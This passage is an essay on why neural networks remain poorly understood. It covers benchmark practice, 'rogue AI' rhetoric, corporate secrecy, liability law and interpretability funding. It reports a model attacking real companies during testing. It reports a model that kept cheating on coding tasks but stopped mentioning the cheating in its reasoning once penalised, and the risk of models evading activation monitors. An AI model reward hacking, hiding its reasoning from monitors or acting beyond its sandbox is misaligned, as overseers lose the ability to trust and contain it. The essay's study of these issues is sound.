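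Tuning alone can make a new method look convincingly better than an older one. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and each averages 80%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point across settings. A team tries its own method with 20 different settings and reports the best score, which will typically be about 81.9%. It runs the older method once and gets about 80%. The team's paper then reports an improvement of nearly two points.

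This has happened with language models. In 2017 Gábor Melis and colleagues gave several designs the same thorough tuning and found that a standard older one beat newer designs that were supposed to have replaced it.

Researchers can often find out which changes mattered without much computing. Removing four changes one at a time, as Rahimi recommended, takes four more training runs. Those runs may take an afternoon for a small network, but they could cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading language model, where skipping them is much easier to excuse.

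Lipton and Steinhardt also complained that papers present guesses as explanations. Their example was batch normalisation, a widely used technique from 2015 that rescales the activations in each layer during training. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", which is roughly how much each layer's inputs keep changing as earlier layers learn. Other researchers repeated this explanation for three years. Then Shibani Santurkar and colleagues added noise that brought the shifting back, and the networks still trained well.

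In this case people already had an explanation and nobody called the matter a mystery, so they had less reason to keep looking. A wrong explanation can keep a field ignorant for longer than admitting that nobody knows.

Published papers show that researchers skipped these available checks, but their motives are only inferred. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest several causes, including rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and incentives that reward short-term success. Reviewers can easily recognise a better benchmark score, while an ablation showing that most of a method is unnecessary makes the paper less impressive. Lipton and Steinhardt don't accuse anyone of planning this, and they admit to some of the same habits.

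### Magic that always works

Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford criticize how people talk about these systems more harshly. In a 2020 article, they coined the term "enchanted determinism" for descriptions of deep learning as both magical and certain. Such descriptions present a system as beyond anyone's understanding, yet able to reliably detect hidden truths about people, such as their emotions or character. They argue that presenting the system as magical protects its makers from accountability, while presenting it as certain encourages others to use it to classify and control people.

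In a study from the same period, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported that a neural network could guess from a dating-site photograph whether someone was gay, far more accurately than people could. They suggested that it might be detecting the effects of hormones on the face. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues offered a more ordinary explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that the answers to a few yes-or-no questions about things like glasses, make-up and facial hair predicted sexual orientation nearly as well as the network did. With this simple check, they could explain most of the network's accuracy by differences in how people present themselves.

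The term fits today's language models less well. Their makers constantly warn that the models make mistakes, which doesn't match the "determinism" part of the term. Amodei also cites the mystery as a reason for more research and for rules on his own industry, which a company would have little reason to do if it wanted to use the mystery as protection.

Interpretability companies can also profit from the mystery. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* quotes one of its investors calling AI models "notoriously nondeterministic black boxes". The word "nondeterministic" is misleading. A model's answers vary mainly because the program picks tokens at random, but the developer can switch that off, and the model would be no easier to understand if it always gave the same answer. Goodfire's own website is more accurate when it calls treating models as black boxes "an unnecessary handicap", since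 people have access to the structures inside them.

Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes the outcome of training as a mystery "at anything other than the coarsest level", by which it means scaling curves. It argues that developers train a model, test it, adjust the setup and train again. Goodfire sells an alternative, so it benefits if customers think developers using current methods can't tell what training will produce. But much of the research on training supports the essay's description.

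### Who went rogue?

The same issue became much more concrete after the break-ins of summer 2026. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review that September. In its Japanese edition, *「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, they argue that talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from a company to its product. The introduction to a Turkish translation, Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), adds that such language advertises the products as superhuman and helps companies avoid answering for what they did.

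Gebru gave more detail in an interview with the Chinese outlet The Paper, reprinted by Eastmoney as *别让“模型失控”成为企业免责的理由* (2026). In her account of the attack on the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's researchers trained models to exploit security holes, and during testing the models did what they had been trained to do. She says the models could reach the internet because nobody had isolated the test properly. She thinks people should ask why the testers failed to control their own environment, and worries that a company whose chatbot says something dangerous to a child will blame the chatbot.

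Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* makes a similar case with less suspicion. It argues that the incidents were not stunts, but that talk of rogue AI is PR spin to cover "bad security hygiene". It also argues that such talk makes it less clear that the people who build and deploy the models are accountable.

The companies' mistakes and the language are both documented. The idea that anyone chose the language to escape blame is an inference, and Anthropic's statements fit it only partly. Anthropic's first account of the break-ins blamed its own operations. Its September assessment called a model reckless, which sounds more like the shift Gebru and Bender describe, but Anthropic had trained that model.

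Gebru's explanation also leaves out the model's recklessness. In Anthropic's replays, stronger hints that the targets were real did not make Claude Mythos 5 any less likely to attack. Proper isolation would have protected the real companies, but the model would have been just as reckless, and Anthropic might not have found out.

A confident claim that there is nothing to find inside language models can also discourage people from looking. Gebru still holds that the models repeat text without understanding it, as she and her co-authors argued in their "stochastic parrots" paper. She also holds that later additions have not changed the underlying mechanism. If that settled how the models work, there would be little reason to look inside them. But the experiments on planned rhymes and on the step from Dallas to Texas revealed mechanisms that the phrase "stochastic parrots" would not have led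 anyone to expect.

Her point about responsibility does not depend on any of this. In the interview she discusses a report that an American military AI system wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and that an officer caught the error shortly before a boarding. She would hold the company responsible if it had promoted the system for a job it couldn't do, and the users responsible if they had acted on its output without checking it. She can make both judgements without knowing which neurons produced the error.

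### What companies keep to themselves

The clearest written evidence is of secrecy, which Burrell listed as one cause of opacity. In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI was founded, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI published the email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

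OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's size, design, training data or training method in its 2023 technical report on the model, citing competition and safety. Other companies have also disclosed less over time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by Stanford researchers, scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

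Companies have also discouraged some kinds of inquiry. When OpenAI released o1, its first model to write out long reasoning before answering, it hid the full reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. Ars Technica reported that OpenAI emailed some users who tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning, threatening to cut off their access. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service deter independent safety research because researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. They asked companies to promise to protect good-faith research.

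Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the data and methods it uses to train its models, including those for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire had used this material to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test fixes that kept the gains in ability. With a closed model, only the company that trained it can do any of this.

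So two signs are well documented here: companies benefit from secrecy, and they discourage some people from looking. As the table shows, both also have innocent explanations, since rivals could copy a published method and criminals could misuse published weights.

This kind of secrecy can't be the main reason a company's own staff don't understand its models, though it may indirectly slow their research. Academics have to work on open models such as Llama and Qwen, so only a few teams can study the most capable systems, and nobody else can take over if those teams change direction.

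### Is "nobody can explain it" a defence?

If courts excused companies that could not explain their models, lawyers would have a good reason to advise companies against trying to explain them. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee argued that American law risked excusing such companies. Many legal tests depend on what somebody intended or could have foreseen, and an opaque system can make both impossible to establish.

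For example, American law bans "spoofing", a form of market manipulation that it defines as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone accepts. Suppose a firm trains a trading program to maximise profit and the program learns to spoof. The firm never intended this, and it may be impossible to show that the program intends anything. Other traders lose money as they would to a human spoofer, but a prosecutor can't prove the case.

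Bathaee proposed that the proof courts require should depend on how well people can supervise or understand an AI system. Where people supervise the system or can see how it works, courts should apply the ordinary tests. Where it is opaque or acts by itself, they should require less proof of intent and causation. A company would then lose some legal protection by not understanding its model, which would remove the incentive to stay ignorant. He opposed making companies liable for everything their AI does, or having regulators set detailed transparency standards, because he thought either would hurt small firms most.

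American lenders must tell rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision. In May 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular saying that, for lenders that use complex algorithms, a "lack of understanding of its own methods" was no defence for a lender's failure to give those reasons. The bureau also said that a lender relying on an after-the-fact approximation of its model must be able to check that the approximation is accurate. This may not be possible if the model is hard to interpret. A lender that can't find the real reasons has to use a different model.

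Lenders' duty to give specific reasons for rejecting an applicant comes from law, so it stands whether or not the bureau keeps its circular. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives rejected applicants a right to the reasons, the regulation that implements it requires those reasons to be specific, and neither makes an exception for complicated models. The circular is only guidance, which the bureau can withdraw without asking Congress, and in May 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew 67 guidance documents. Enforcement is less certain, since the bureau also announced in 2025 that it would halve its examinations of companies, though applicants can sue lenders themselves.

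The defence that Gebru fears, that the chatbot said it and not the company, has already failed once. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. When he claimed the money, the airline argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay.

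California has since made the principle law. From January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. But they can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which is the gap in liability that worried Bathaee.

The European Union has narrowed that gap for defective products. Under rules that member states must apply from 9 December 2026, a court can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer then has to show otherwise, so it is more likely to have to pay for the harm when nobody can explain how the product works.

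American courts also have a doctrine, willful blindness, for people who choose not to know. In 2011 the Supreme Court said that the defendant must believe a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Most of the ignorance about neural networks would not meet the second requirement, because declining to fund a difficult research programme is not much like refusing to look at information that is already available.

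Nobody has documented an AI company cancelling an investigation of its model because the results might be used in court. The law leaves companies a motive to do so, mostly where liability depends on what they could have foreseen, but the claim that a company has acted on this motive is only an inference.

### Following the money

The best evidence that companies don't cultivate ignorance is that they pay people to reduce it. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have had interpretability teams for years, and much of the research described so far comes from them. Unlike tobacco companies in the 1960s, they have published results that make their products look less impressive, such as the finding that Claude gives a false account of how it adds.

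Companies' spending on interpretability is harder to determine because they don't publish budgets for it. The available figures suggest that they spend little on it compared with other research. The interpretability start-up Goodfire raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, a hundred times as much. The comparison is rough, since one figure is a funding round and the other is a company's computing bill for a year.

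OpenAI's treatment of its own safety researchers is stronger evidence. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The same team trained the autoencoder on GPT-4. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to that much computing power, and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

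OpenAI had the resources to find out and had promised to use them, but by these accounts it did not. This isn't evidence that it wanted to remain ignorant, since its products needed the same chips and it may simply have cared more about them. In that case, it accepted not knowing rather than cultivated it.

By 2026 OpenAI had a more pressing reason to find out how its models work. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches that summer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. OpenAI was considering paying at least $5 billion for Goodfire, an interpretability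 company, which is at least as much as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on all its research computing in 2024.

Goodfire reportedly declined. On 16 November OpenAI announced a different arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, under which researchers from Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire's researchers will use its tools to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

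Mowshowitz thinks this looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", and that seems right. That makes it a weak independent check but, if anything, better evidence that OpenAI wants to know. A company that only wanted to look open would have less use for findings addressed to its own engineers.

The other three have more of a public role. Transluce, which Steinhardt now runs, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

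Some of the terms are much more restrictive than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although it may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

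Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees matter because they "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules about employees come closest to a documented case of limiting what inspectors can learn. An employee can mention something that an assessor with access to the files would never have thought to check. Confidentiality is a plausible reason for the restriction, but having assessors sign confidentiality agreements would also protect most secrets.

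Gebru objects to such programmes for a different reason. In the Eastmoney interview she doubts that METR is independent of Anthropic, because it has taken money from the same circle of donors who invested in Anthropic and because their members know each other socially. She would rather have experienced security specialists do the job. Shared assumptions could indeed lead both sides to overlook the same things. But the connection did not stop METR from publishing something uncomfortable. Its November report on how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field, as NPR notes.

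### Not looking, without meaning to

Cammarata describes ignorance that nobody seems to have wanted. He has said that he spent most of a decade not looking at the model itself, even though his career had been devoted to understanding models.

Cammarata writes that interpretability researchers began by studying networks directly, but once they believed in superposition, they invented increasingly sophisticated ways to separate the features and usually ignored the original network.

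After that, researchers had few occasions in their ordinary work to notice a mistake. They could spend years making autoencoders more accurate without examining a single neuron. Low scores for neurons in 2023 seemed to confirm that examining them was pointless. The idea of recursive generalization was published in 2021, but only in what Cammarata calls a "forgotten subsection" of a paper.

Two of the four signs are present. The claim that neurons were unreadable rested partly on a single published circuit, and it lasted for years without a second. Researchers could also have tested the claim long before 2026 by retraining InceptionV1 with later design improvements, which would have taken little compute because the model is tiny by current standards. But no one has documented any discouragement, and it is hard to see who would have gained from the mistake. Researchers who built autoencoders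 published papers on them, but being first to show that neurons were readable would have made for better papers.

The lack of understanding of neural networks resembles the case of the peacock flower more than that of tobacco. People paid attention to what their tools and measures of success favored, and the rest stayed unknown although nothing prevented anyone from studying it.

The example depends on Cammarata being right, and some of his critics think he has overstated his case. If most of what matters is in combinations of neurons, the detour through autoencoders may have set the field back much less than he believes. The field also never abandoned neurons completely, since Arora and colleagues went back to them before Cammarata published. And in 2023 researchers tested neurons before giving up on them, as one would want.

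Training can also destroy evidence, even when developers are trying to make a model safer. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could cheat on, and penalised it whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but mostly stopped writing about it, so the developers knew less than if they had left its reasoning alone. The team recommended that companies avoid penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, even if that means tolerating some bad behaviour.

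The same thing can happen with tools that read activations. If developers find a pattern that indicates unwanted behaviour and penalise the model for showing it, the model may learn to produce the behaviour without the detectable pattern. Goodfire acknowledges this danger but reports that it can be avoided in some cases. When it trained a model to invent fewer facts, it ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, so that the model in training could not evade detection by changing its activations. The detector still worked on the finished model. To keep an independent check, the company suggests using one set of interpretability tools in training and a different set for testing. This works only as long as nobody trains on the second set.
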